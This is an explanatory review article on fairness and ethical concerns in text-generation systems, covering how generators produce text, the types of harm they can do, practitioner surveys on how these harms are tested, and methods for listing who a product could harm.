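# Fairness and ethical concerns raised by text-generation systems in use

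## How text generators work and the kinds of harm they can do

Natural language generation (NLG) is the branch of computing concerned with systems that write. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé III and colleagues, 2022) describes such systems as ones that "generate new or altered text". This includes programs that shorten a report, translate a letter or make an angry email polite, as well as those that compose a weather bulletin from sensor readings. Some of these systems are decades old and involve no machine learning. The best known today are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to follow instructions.

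A large part of the world's population now uses text generators. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (3 December 2026), which relays Bloomberg. In February the company had reported 900 million. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), gave monthly figures of 950 million users for the Gemini app and more than 1 billion for AI Mode, a part of Google Search that answers in prose. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that writing is one of the three leading uses of ChatGPT, along with practical guidance and looking for information. Two-thirds of writing requests ask for changes to text the user supplied, according to the United Nations University's summary of a 2025 usage study.

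### Three ways of producing text

The oldest method is the template. A person writes a sentence with gaps in it, such as "Rain will reach [town] by [hour]", and a program fills the gaps from a database. Real systems add rules for plurals, word order and which facts to mention, but every word comes from the data or from a person's decision, which limits what can go wrong. If the data is false, the sentence will be false. The template's author may also have built in an assumption. For example, a form letter with one slot for a husband and one for a wife has no sensible output for two married women. But the program cannot invent a fact that isn't in the data or the rules, or produce an insult that nobody wrote. Someone can also read all the templates before release.

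Neural networks write more smoothly, but they also state things that the data do not support, which researchers call hallucination. Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, review remedies ranging from cleaning the training data to planning the content before wording it. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had an LLM write a rule-based program, which a person can check line by line, and used that program to generate the text. On WebNLG, a standard collection of facts paired with sentences, the program scored better on two automatic measures of quality than the same LLM writing the sentences directly. It also hallucinated less than BART, an older language model that they trained on the same data. Because the two comparisons use different models, they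 do not establish that the program hallucinates less than the LLM, but they do show that rule-based systems are still viable.

A system can also choose from existing replies, as Google's Smart Reply did in the email app Inbox. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, collected a few million of the most frequent sentences from anonymised email and grouped them by intent, such as thanking, apologising or declining. Human raters then checked whether the top replies in each group belonged there. When a message arrived, a neural network searched this set for the most likely answers, and the app showed three.

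The network could have composed its own replies, but the engineers limited it to a fixed set because it had learnt from real mail, where the most likely answer may be "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone". Removing swear words from the vocabulary would not have solved this, since people can be offensive in ordinary words. A fixed set prevents any other reply from appearing, but a harmless reply can still be suggested for the wrong message, such as "Sounds fun!" in response to news of a funeral. The raters were asked about meaning, so a reply could pass their check and still be too familiar for a stranger.

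An LLM does without the fixed set. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given everything so far, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If *c* is the request and *w*₁ to *w*ₘ are the tokens of the answer, then

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_m \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(w_i \mid c,\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

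which means that the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Smart Reply's network, an earlier kind, rested on the same formula. The engineers simply used the numbers to rank sentences from their list.

An LLM can make almost any kind of mistake, such as stating a falsehood, repeating a stereotype, or answering well in one dialect and badly in another. People tolerate these mistakes because an LLM can also handle requests that nobody foresaw.

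Random sampling is one of two features of LLMs that matter a great deal for testing. At each step, the software can either take the most likely token or draw one at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Chatbots commonly draw at random, which makes the text less repetitive but also means that the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model adds a patronising remark to one answer in fifty. A tester who reads a single answer will miss the problem 98% of the time, and a tester who reads a hundred will still miss it about 13% of the time. A service that gives a million such answers a day will produce about 20,000 of these remarks.

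The other is post-training, which follows initial training on a vast body of text. Initial training produces a model that continues any passage, including a bigoted one, the way such passages tend to continue. In post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that people (or other models standing in for people) prefer. This changes how likely the model is to produce a given answer but does not erase what it learnt before. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, since the next round of post-training may change how the model writes about some group even if nobody intended it to.

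### From model to product

Users generally encounter an LLM as part of a product. The product usually includes a prompt that puts the developer's standing instructions before the user's request. It may also retrieve documents for the model to draw on, and filter what goes in and what comes out. The interface determines how many drafts appear and how prominently, and often a person edits the text or sends it. Harm can arise at any of these points. For example, if a company's assistant retrieves an out-of-date staff page, it may refer to a transgender employee by a former name, and changing the model would not correct the page.

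Smart Reply shows how much the parts around the main network can change what users see. Before that network ran, another that needed less computation screened incoming mail and dropped messages that did not suit a short reply, including those on sensitive topics. Only about 11% of messages got suggestions. Kannan and colleagues also noticed that the main network scored positive replies much higher than refusals. They attributed this to email manners, since people who decline often avoid a blunt no. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten replies with the best adjusted scores all amounted to yes. The engineers therefore added a rule that replaced the third suggestion with a refusal if the top suggestions included a clear yes but no refusal. For this message, the user saw two acceptances and an apology.

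Someone who tested only the network would have concluded that the product nudges people into agreeing to things, while someone who tested only the finished app would have missed the network's bias toward agreement and the chance that a redesign might let that bias back into the product. The app also discarded every message that was not in English, which nobody could discover by studying only the wording of its suggestions.

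The last safeguard was the user, who had to tap a reply before it was sent. It is unclear how much protection this gives. Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from the first position and 20% from the third. This may be because the ranking was good, but the figures would look the same if a fair number of people tapped whatever came first.

### The types of harm

An adverse impact is any harm that a system does to anyone, even if it affects all groups equally. For example, a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong dose of a medicine has an adverse impact. Harm becomes a fairness concern when it falls more heavily on some groups than on others, and researchers commonly distinguish three types of such harm.

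Allocative harm occurs when a group receives less of a resource or opportunity, such as care, work or credit. Text generators seldom allocate these directly, but people act on the text they produce. For example, a tool that summarises job applications might tend to omit the early career of anyone who took years off to raise children. A recruiter who read only the summaries would then interview fewer mothers.

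Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups of users than for others. A support chatbot might answer a billing question on the first try for customers who write standard English, while a customer who writes Nigerian Pidgin has to rephrase it four times. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists this extra labour as a separate harm, alongside alienation and the loss of the service's benefit.

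A text causes representational harm when it demeans or stereotypes a group, shows it less favourably than others, or leaves it out. A travel-guide generator does this by describing immigrant districts as "gritty" and otherwise similar districts as "lively", even if no resident loses a job as a result.

Representational harm is the hardest of these to define. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, attribute part of the difficulty to the word "harm", which researchers use both for what a system produces and for what happens in the world as a result. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between words, the act they perform and its consequences. "Can you pass the salt?" is a string of words that makes a request, and the consequence may be that someone passes the salt. On their account, stereotyping, demeaning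 and erasure are acts, like requesting. The harm is the consequence that an unjust ranking of social groups becomes more firmly fixed. Stereotyping presents members of a group as similar to each other and different from other people, and treats some trait as the mark of a genuine member. Demeaning sets a group apart and lowers its status, without making any trait a test of membership. Erasure flattens differences that matter to people, as when a text presents bisexuality as unreal.

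Corvi and colleagues hold that some of this harm occurs as soon as the text is generated, because reproducing the ranking already reinforces it, while changes in what people believe or feel may come later. One objection is that a draft reinforces very little if its user deletes it. The distinction is still useful to people who doubt the claim, because testers can read outputs directly, but finding out how those outputs affect beliefs requires a study of people.

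The types of harm overlap. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, found more than one type in about 80% of the articles, and its taxonomy adds harms to relations between people and to society at large. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), work on generative systems often counts quality-of-service harms as representational harms. This has some merit, since Pidgin speakers whom a chatbot serves badly may well conclude that their language does not count. But it obscures a practical difference in testing, because testers find worse service by comparing how well different users get their tasks done, whereas they find stereotypes by reading the text.

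### Who can be harmed

When a manager asks an AI assistant to draft an employee's performance review, the manager is the user, the employee is the person written about, and a promotion panel reads the result. A colleague who wants the same promotion may lose out because of the system without ever using it.

Quality-of-service harm by definition affects the user. If the assistant doesn't handle the manager's English well, the manager has to spend time fixing the draft. Allocative harm is more likely to affect the employee or the colleague. The panel can also be harmed if a misleading review leads it to make a bad decision, or if its members have to read something insulting about people like themselves. Representational harm extends to members of the group who have no connection with the company if the panel thinks a little less of the whole group after reading the review.

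These people also differ in what they can see. The manager sees the draft and can change it. The employee sees the final version at best, and may not know that a machine wrote it. The panel sees a finished document but not the prompt, and the colleague sees nothing. A company that waits for complaints can therefore expect to hear mainly from users, and least from the people its product writes about.

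### Why text is harder to judge than a decision

The outcomes of a yes-or-no decision are easy to count, since people agree on what a refusal is. A bank can compare approval rates between groups, or ask whether an applicant would have got the same answer as a member of another group, though people disagree about which comparison is right.

Zhou and colleagues found considerable worry about adverse impacts among the people who build and study text-generation systems. They start from the difficulty that there are often many valid ways to express the same content. Even short emails vary widely. In a sample of 10 million brief replies, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once. Whether two people get the same text therefore doesn't settle whether they were treated fairly. For example, a leaflet on parental leave that assumes a mother and a father serves two fathers badly,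 even though everyone gets the same text.

Text may also do harm through tone, emphasis or omission, even when no single sentence is at fault. Suppose an LLM drafts references for two people with the same record. Daniel's letter praises him for cutting a project's costs by a fifth. Amina's letter calls her warm, reliable and a pleasure to work with, but doesn't mention that she made the same saving. Every sentence in both letters is true and kind, so a filter for offensive language would pass them, and a reader who saw only Amina's letter would find nothing wrong with it.

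Corvi and colleagues include such cases by counting positive and neutral generalisations as stereotypes, along with hostile ones. They also point out that erasure is especially hard to identify because it is often an omission. To notice what is missing from Amina's letter, a tester has to know what could have been there. The tester also has to read enough letters to tell whether the omission is a pattern or a result of random sampling.

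After that, somebody must decide how large a difference matters. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* recommends that the designers of a measurement set a threshold and justify it for the particular use. This seems right, because the same difference can be trivial in one product and serious in another. For example, a slightly cooler tone towards one group may do no harm in a list of restaurant tips, but in a job reference it can lose someone the job.

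## What developers worry about and what they test

Practitioners, meaning anyone who researches, builds, deploys or evaluates text generators, decide what to measure and how large a difference is too large. Zhou and colleagues describe in detail how practitioners worked before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They interviewed 18 people from 12 organisations, then surveyed a wider group about the themes that came up. After removing spam, they had 61 responses, 31 from academics and 30 from people who worked at least partly outside universities.

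Despite worries about harm, few of the survey's respondents measured it. Many interviewees thought of toxic language first among ethical issues, but only 30% of survey respondents systematically checked for it. Only 20% systematically measured other problems of fairness and inclusion. About 37% thought their own project had no adverse impacts, but this figure is slightly uncertain because it comes from an open question about which impacts concerned people. Someone who wrote "none" may have meant only that they weren't worried about any.

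One reason for the gap is that many respondents did not expect anyone to use what they built. About a quarter had no plans to deploy their system, and 34% agreed that fairness matters less for academic prototypes. This is a problem because other people build products on prototypes.

Another reason is that people thought of fairness as somebody else's job. In the survey, 36% called it a separate research area from evaluating text generators. Non-academics were more likely to say so than academics (47% against 26%), but they were also more likely to measure fairness systematically (30% against 10%, or roughly nine people against three). So people who call fairness separate don't necessarily neglect it, since a company may have a team for it. In the interviews, though, some people who built models left fairness to whoever worked on the features that users see, while a participant from the product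 side left it to researchers because product teams didn't have the time.

Publishing also shaped what people tested. Reporting results in a paper was one aim of evaluation for 77% of respondents. One interviewee said reviewers care how many benchmarks a model has been run on, not whether it is more biased than other models. When asked to choose up to three criteria that mattered most, 77% included correctness.

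These percentages describe 61 people whom Zhou and colleagues reached through their own contacts, social media and referrals. Most worked on English-language systems and lived in the Global North. The researchers call the numbers "only indicative".

### The belief in neutral language

In the same survey, 57% of respondents said that a text generator should have a neutral voice, where "voice" meant a style of writing or a persona, and 52% thought that output should follow standard grammar, with standard English given as the example. But only 16% called their own system's voice neutral, and another 21% said it had no voice. Only 18% systematically measured the style of the output.

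Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between groups, doubt that any language is neutral. They hold that all language has a social origin, and that standard English is one variety among many, which schools, publishers and governments happened to adopt. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) describes the belief that this variety is superior as a bias towards an idealised, uniform language, with the goal of suppressing variation. According to *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), standardisation accompanied nation-building, colonialism and the creation of a public sphere that only looked neutral.

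*Versteasch du mi?* also argues that standard language, universal schooling and mass literacy together produced a body of text large and uniform enough for statistical modelling. If that is right, LLMs could not exist without standardisation, and a developer who sets no style will tend to get the standard one. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) goes further and calls the models "ideological actors". This seems an odd description, since the beliefs belong to people, but the paper's narrower claim that LLMs are not neutral tools holds either way.

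This belief excludes people who speak other varieties of English, including African American, Appalachian, Irish, Indian and Chicano English. Ordinary evaluation can exclude them unintentionally. In African American English, "She be working late" means that she usually works late, while "She working late" means that she is working late now. A grader who applies school grammar marks both as errors and misses the distinction. One of the interviewees in 2022 had learnt from linguists that grammaticality and fluency are different, but said that most people in the field didn't know this. If a team treats the two as the same, these sentences also lose marks for fluency, which 44% of respondents ranked among their most important criteria. The team then picks the version of the model that avoids such sentences.

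Similarly, if developers assume that it is always improper for a machine to mention race, the system will avoid subjects that matter a great deal to some of its users.

There is a decent case for using standard English in many products. A bank's letters have to be clear to as many customers as possible, and many people who speak another variety at home would choose the standard for a letter about their mortgage. But standard English is still a particular voice chosen for a particular purpose, and developers who think the output has no voice have no reason to find out whom that choice inconveniences. Zhou and colleagues could not establish how beliefs about language affected the evaluations that people ran, so it is unclear how often this happens.

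### Fears about the technology as a whole

By late 2024 the worries had spread well beyond toxic text. The evidence comes from an October 2024 survey of members of SIGGEN, the association of researchers in the field, which van Miltenburg reported in January 2025 in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*. The survey covered "dual use", which here means both deliberate misuse of research and any unintended consequence of it that harms people.

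Many of the respondents' fears concerned deception, including large-scale disinformation, impersonation, personalised scams, and persuasive text that pushes people into behaviour that harms them. Respondents also worried that an abundance of machine-written text would make useful pages harder to find, that bots would crowd out sincere conversation online, and that writers would lose their income. They mentioned students handing in essays they did not write, and journals having to deal with generated manuscripts and reviews. Some feared that people would rely on wrong or biased text, which in the worst case could kill a patient, and that patients would lose the chance to talk to a real doctor. Energy and water use were also concerns.

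Fairness between groups received relatively little attention. It came up in concerns about biased output, the neglect of languages with few speakers, and a loss of diversity when a few models write so much of what people read.

The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that practitioners have become more worried since 2022. Zhou and colleagues asked about the respondent's own project, while van Miltenburg asked about the technology in general. It is much easier to name the harms of a technology than those of one's own work. The sample was also tiny, with 23 replies from a mailing list of 400 to 500 people. The report gives no counts for most of the concerns, and the survey did not record whether respondents worked in universities or companies.

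Two respondents rejected the question. One wrote that people could misuse this technology like any other, and saw nothing specific to text generation. The other called the question "ridiculous", saying one could ask the same about matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink.

Van Miltenburg accepted that people can misuse anything, but argued that academics hold a privileged position because society pays them to acquire and share knowledge, so they should ask what kind of society they want and how their work affects it. If some harms are avoidable, it is worth thinking about how to avoid them.

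This explains why researchers should care, but it does not really answer the complaint that text generation is nothing special. The other respondents answer it better. Unlike a hammer, a text generator can impersonate someone's bank or write ten thousand product reviews overnight. Several of the fears depend on text being easy to produce in bulk and easy to mistake for a person's. Some of the harms can also occur without anyone intending them, though the first objector seems to have assumed otherwise. For example, a patient can be harmed by trusting a wrong summary.

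Another respondent suggested that people who dislike AI can choose not to use it. Van Miltenburg pointed out that nearly all the listed harms come from other people's use. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot can still receive a scam email written with one.

### Why published tests go unused

Several of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees blamed the lack of fairness testing on a lack of tools. They wanted ready-to-use metrics that worked at scale, and 34% of survey respondents thought automatic metrics could test fairness adequately. Researchers have since published many such metrics, and *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) examines what became of them.

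Between June and August 2024, researchers interviewed 12 practitioners whose work included evaluating LLM-based systems for representational harms, such as stereotyping. Half worked at large technology companies and the rest at start-ups, large firms in other industries and a non-profit. The practitioners knew of many public instruments, including StereoSet, a benchmark of prompts that may draw out stereotypes, but at most one or two of them used any given instrument.

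Harvey and colleagues structured the interviews around seven qualities that a good instrument should have. The table defines each quality and shows how much it counted when participants chose an instrument.

| Quality | Meaning | Weight in participants' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | It measures what people think it measures | Decisive for all 12 |
| Specificity | It fits the particular system, its uses and its setting | Decisive for all 12 |
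| Interpretability | People can understand the results | Usually came up only after validity and specificity |
| Actionability | People can act on the results | Usually came up only after validity and specificity |
| Reliability | It gives similar results when people use it in similar ways | A concern, but seldom a reason for rejection |
| Scalability | It copes with a growing workload | A concern, mainly for checks on live systems |
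| Extensibility | People can adapt it to other systems and uses | Nobody reported considering it |

The researchers drew up this list from their own experience and earlier papers, then prompted participants about it. Nobody added an eighth quality, but because of this prompting, that is weak evidence that the list is complete. The order of priority is more informative because it came from what participants described doing.

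Participants questioned whether existing tests were valid and specific enough for their products. One had examined a dataset that was supposed to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors, and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Another said that every public benchmark their team used had a few rows that made no sense, which made them doubt the rest. Tests written for open-ended chat did not suit a workplace product, and a general list of racial stereotypes might have little to do with what a particular system would write.

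Results could also be hard to use. One participant asked what benchmark score should count as a problem. Some participants gave low priority to measuring harms they did not already know how to reduce. This is sensible for a busy individual, but the company may then never learn how common those harms are, and so never have a reason to look for remedies.

Reliability ranked low, which is surprising given that LLMs use random sampling to generate text. Harvey and colleagues suspect that participants rejected most instruments over validity or specificity before they considered reliability.

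Half of the participants also worried that a model may do well on even a good public benchmark because the test was in its training data. That data comes from the internet, where public benchmarks are posted, and LLM developers seldom disclose what it includes. According to *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier and shorter account of the same interviews, some participants found suitable benchmarks but used them only as inspiration for private ones. Keeping a benchmark private protects it from this problem but prevents anyone outside the company from judging its quality.

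Participants also faced obstacles unrelated to quality. Some could not send customers' data to outside tools, some could not use a dataset under its licence, and some had no time to search for what already existed. One organisation preferred a short list of cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing, but it was not obvious how to turn a large benchmark into thirty such cases. Another participant considered building an instrument for a European language with few resources but decided too few people would use it.

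Two of the 12 felt they had less commercial reason to measure representational harms than other kinds, such as poor quality of service. Some had colleagues who thought post-trained models were so unlikely to produce demeaning text that measuring it was pointless. Those colleagues may be right about insults, but their reasoning does not cover omissions like the one in Amina's reference.

The 12 interviewees are probably not typical. Harvey and colleagues sent cold emails to 73 people and got only one interview, partly because of confidentiality agreements. People who had struggled with public instruments may also have been more willing to talk. The interviews identify obstacles but cannot show how common they are.

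Developers who build their own tests do not necessarily get better ones. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate datasets for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They concluded that these practitioners' idea of risk tended to leave out the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Harvey and colleagues' participants found much the same details missing from public instruments.

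### Informal checks and results that lead nowhere

People read the output themselves because they lack measurement tools they trust. In 2022, 77% of respondents often or always examined generated text by hand, but only 38% of those usually followed any formal method. One interviewee described reading a lot of samples and choosing whichever model seemed better overall.

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found much the same among people who build products on LLMs. Between February and May 2025, they interviewed 19 practitioners in fields such as healthcare, law and education, most of whom used models that other companies had trained. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the system out and judging it by feel.

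Some of these checks were fairly orderly. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like that character when spoken aloud, and scored it in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist working on tools for law enforcement used a first informal session to decide what to look for, then generated many more samples with different prompts and settings for users to rate.

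Seventeen participants also collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts and 13 tried automated tests, though one called general benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. Three had an LLM grade the output.

Zhou and colleagues treated unstructured reading as a weakness, but Van der Maden and colleagues defend it as a necessary adaptation, arguing that LLM output varies and that people legitimately disagree about what a good answer is. They want to make the practice more systematic and doubt that better metrics will replace it. Their argument is persuasive for general quality, because people can often tell that a line of dialogue is wrong before they can explain why.

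Informal reading is less persuasive as a test of fairness. One team in the study had tested a chatbot and noticed no problems until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. The developers had relied on their own sense of what felt right. Informal reading also tends to miss rare faults, so although it is a good way to discover what to test for, it is poor evidence that a harm is uncommon.

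Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, the problem that gives the study its title. In the same incident, the team believed the woman but could not tell from the word "patronising" whether to change the instructions on tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the whole flow of the conversation.

More precise results can be just as hard to use, because a bad score may come from the prompt, the model, the amount of randomness, the retrieval of documents or some combination of these. Six such parts with three possible settings each would make 3⁶ = 729 versions of the product. Changing one part at a time would take only 12 further tests, but it can miss a fault that appears only when two settings occur together.

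Sometimes the obstacle was organisational rather than technical. One participant's team measured "groundedness", the degree to which answers rest on the documents retrieved. The participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product if scores were bad. The best answer was that the team would watch for trends. Better diagnosis would not have helped, because nobody had decided what score was unacceptable. Another participant described colleagues who learnt of problems late in development and released the product anyway, promising to deal with them later.

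Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that, before building each component, a team decide how it is most likely to fail, how they would notice the failure, and what they could then adjust. They also advise keeping a log and making one change at a time. This advice is based on teams that seemed to manage better, and nobody has yet tested whether it works. The participants were talking about evaluation in general, so the figure of 17 out of 19 does not measure how often findings about fairness lead to no change.

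### What had changed by 2026

The widest view comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 161 practitioner studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and similar concerns.

In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested for fairness, and those who had often did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, many have reported established procedures at their companies. Most of this evidence of progress compares different people at different times, but in one study the same 26 practitioners were interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023, and they also saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

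Support for fairness work has not kept up with awareness of the problem. More than 120 of the 161 papers report a lack of expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies put other development work first. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews covering 23 countries, similarly reports that teams regularly put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness.

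Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern systems that make predictions or decisions, and they say it remains unclear whether the findings on documentation, accountability and expertise apply to generative AI. They name leading laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as places that researchers still need to study. Knowledge about generative products is also split between companies, since the firm that trains a model may not see how a product's users fare, and the firm that sells the product may not know how the model was developed. Of the 161 papers reviewed, only nine included participants from Asia. Nearly all of the 161 relied on what people said about their work, and just three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people as they work.

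Some habits seem to have lasted from 2022 to 2026. People still rely heavily on reading output by hand, distrust the automatic scores they use, and confuse the quality they want with the number used to measure it. In 2022 an interviewee, when asked what made a text generator good, answered with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Van der Maden and colleagues found the same confusion, though some of their participants were working to clear it up, for example by defining "useful" as saving money or improving quality.

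Attitudes to metrics have changed more. In 2022, 54% of respondents thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible, while product builders in 2025 tended to choose a few that they could act on or explain to colleagues. Interviewees in 2022 also wanted ready-made fairness metrics, but those interviewed in 2024 had plenty available and mostly didn't use them.

All of these comparisons are loose because the studies drew on different kinds of people. Half of the 2022 survey's respondents were academics, the 12 interviewees in the 2024 study evaluated harms as part of their jobs, and the 19 participants in the 2025 study built products. Van der Maden and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write that 77% of the 2022 respondents evaluated their systems primarily to publish. The question let respondents select several aims, including publication.

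Nobody has repeated the 2022 survey with a similar group, so there is no way to tell whether the share who systematically measure fairness has risen from 20%. Changes in the belief in neutral language are even harder to track, because neither the SIGGEN survey nor the interviews of 2024 and 2025 were designed to cover it.

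## Listing who could be harmed by a given product

A team can't test for a harm that nobody on it has thought of. The developers of the patronising chatbot learnt of the problem only because a young Black woman happened to try it. It is safer to list whom a product could harm, and how, before release and to base the tests on that list.

Suppose a housing association wants an LLM to draft letters to tenants who are behind on their rent. The team would work through five steps:

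1. Describe the use and its setting. "It drafts letters" is too vague. "Officers send 200 letters a week after a quick read" shows that the human check is weak.
2. List the people affected, including those who never touch the product. Here they are the officer, the tenant, and perhaps a child who translates the letter for a parent.
3. Go through the types of harm for each person. The letter might state the wrong debt, which could happen to anyone. It might mention a payment plan to some groups of tenants less often than to others (allocative harm), or talk down to people with foreign names (representational harm). The tool might also misread notes by officers who don't write standard English (quality-of-service harm).
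4. Rank the harms by severity and likelihood. A missing payment plan could cost someone their home, so it matters more than a stiff tone, even if it is rarer.
5. Record what the team left out and why. If nobody considered letters in Somali because the tool writes only English, the record should say so. Somali-speaking tenants may be worse off for that gap, and a later team may add the language.

Ranking the harms takes the most judgement. A common shortcut is to score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them, but then a rare eviction (5 × 1) gets the same score as a slightly stiff tone in every letter (1 × 5). Severity alone is also hard to reduce to one number. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how chatbots treat disabled people, uses three separate ratings: how fast someone must respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person. It keeps them separate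 because dangerous physical advice may break no law, while denying someone the vote may put nobody in physical danger.

There is little evidence on how likely harms are. According to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), more than half the cases in a public database of AI incidents involved unreliable models, and 30.9% involved irresponsible use, unintended use or over-reliance. These are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how likely a product is to fail. Amina's reference would never appear in such a database, because nobody would notice what it left out.

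### What a checklist covers

Smiley, Schilder and colleagues (2017), in *Say the Right Thing Right*, offered an ethics checklist for text generators. They worked at Thomson Reuters, where they had built a program that described economic statistics in words. The checklist has 12 questions in four areas:

- Human consequences: whether there are ethical objections to building the system, how it could disadvantage a user, and whether it uses personal information.
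- Data: whether the data is accurate, whether any rankings mislead, whether the system checks for missing values, and whether there are outliers.
- Generation: whether the developers can defend how the text is written, whether its style matches their own, and who is watching the machines.
- Provenance: whether the developers will disclose their methods and their data sources.

Five of the questions overlap with an earlier list for newsrooms, Thomas Kent's *An ethical checklist for robot journalism* (2015). Kent advises testing summarising software extensively, and gives the example of a program that reduced the Book of Genesis to bullet points and left out the Garden of Eden.

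The questions about data are the most developed, and they show how a program can mislead readers with correct figures. The World Bank counts three countries in North America (Bermuda, Canada and the United States) and sometimes has figures for only two. "Second highest in the region" then means last. If only one country reports, a program can describe it as both the highest and the lowest. Smiley and colleagues propose a check that counts the members of a group before the program writes "the largest". If there is only one, the program should state that. Missing years can also mislead readers. The World Bank's life expectancy series for Curaçao lacked three of the six years from 2009 to 2014, so a sentence about the trend would need to mention the gap.

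They also describe a system that writes updates for the parents of newborn babies in medical care. If a baby has died or become much sicker, the system produces no text and refers the parents to a human medic. A team that lists only bad sentences can overlook cases like this, where any generated sentence would be wrong.

The checklist covers harm to people less thoroughly. It includes a question about how the system could disadvantage a user, but none about how it could affect the people it describes or whether it treats groups differently. In the sample answer, for the Thomson Reuters program, the team anticipated no disadvantages. Yet the same paper explains how readers can be disadvantaged if they don't know that a text has been personalised, if it uses terms they don't understand, or if speech software reads its numbers badly. Smiley and colleagues present the list as a starting point,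 and it suits programs that turn data into text better than it suits chatbots.

### Why teams overlook harms

In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began asking researchers to include a statement on the possible social impact of their work. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examines how researchers responded in 35 of the accepted papers.

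Some researchers took "benefit" to mean benefit to companies or governments, and "harm" to mean war or mass disaster, which left out harm to individuals. Others blamed future users or engineers for anything that might go wrong. Some treated a technical advance as good in itself, or thought theoretical work was exempt. One statement said that a failure "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Better statements named several groups of people, acknowledged uncertainty and gave examples of failure. A few also discussed the risks of their own remedies.

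Boyarskaya and colleagues attribute these gaps to "failures of imagination", a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. They call this a conjecture, and their evidence can't confirm it. They don't report how common each pattern was, and a researcher who writes "no harm" may have imagined one and preferred not to mention it. Still, their advice is practical. For each person on the list, a team should ask how vulnerable that person is, how much control they have over the system, what they could lose (such as an opportunity, their dignity or their peace of mind), and whether the loss would be immediate or gradual. Boyarskaya and colleagues also warn that a general checklist can narrow what people think of.

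Lack of interest is another explanation. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation that already had templates and training for responsible AI ("RAI" in the title). One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness, and one team filled in its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. These people hadn't tried to imagine harms because they thought the exercise had nothing to do with them.

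*ECHO* (2025) notes that existing methods tend to rely on documentation, reported incidents or a defined design, so a team can use them only once the product has taken shape. By then, the product is harder to change. Boyarskaya and colleagues cite an older version of this dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change only while its effects are hard to foresee. It is therefore sensible to draw up a first list from the description of the use alone and review it whenever the product changes.

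### What helps people find more

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether stories written by an LLM help people identify harms. They asked 29 practitioners to list harms from their own projects in two rounds, the first without stories. In the second round, some read plain stories that an LLM had written from a single instruction, while others read vivid ones from a longer process designed to make the harm concrete, severe and surprising. In one of the vivid stories, software that schedules lift repairs by usage neglects the lift that a disabled employee depends on.

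People who read the plain stories added an average of 0.31 new categories of harm, against 1.38 for those who read the vivid ones, and they spent half as long on the task (8.3 minutes against 16.6). One reader of the plain stories asked whether they could copy one into the form. Everyone did the round without stories first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the change between rounds, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between the two kinds of story. A bigger limitation is that the study counted categories of harm without measuring how likely the harms were, and vivid stories may draw attention to improbable disasters. In a separate check, an LLM grader judged 89% of the vivid stories relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the plain ones.

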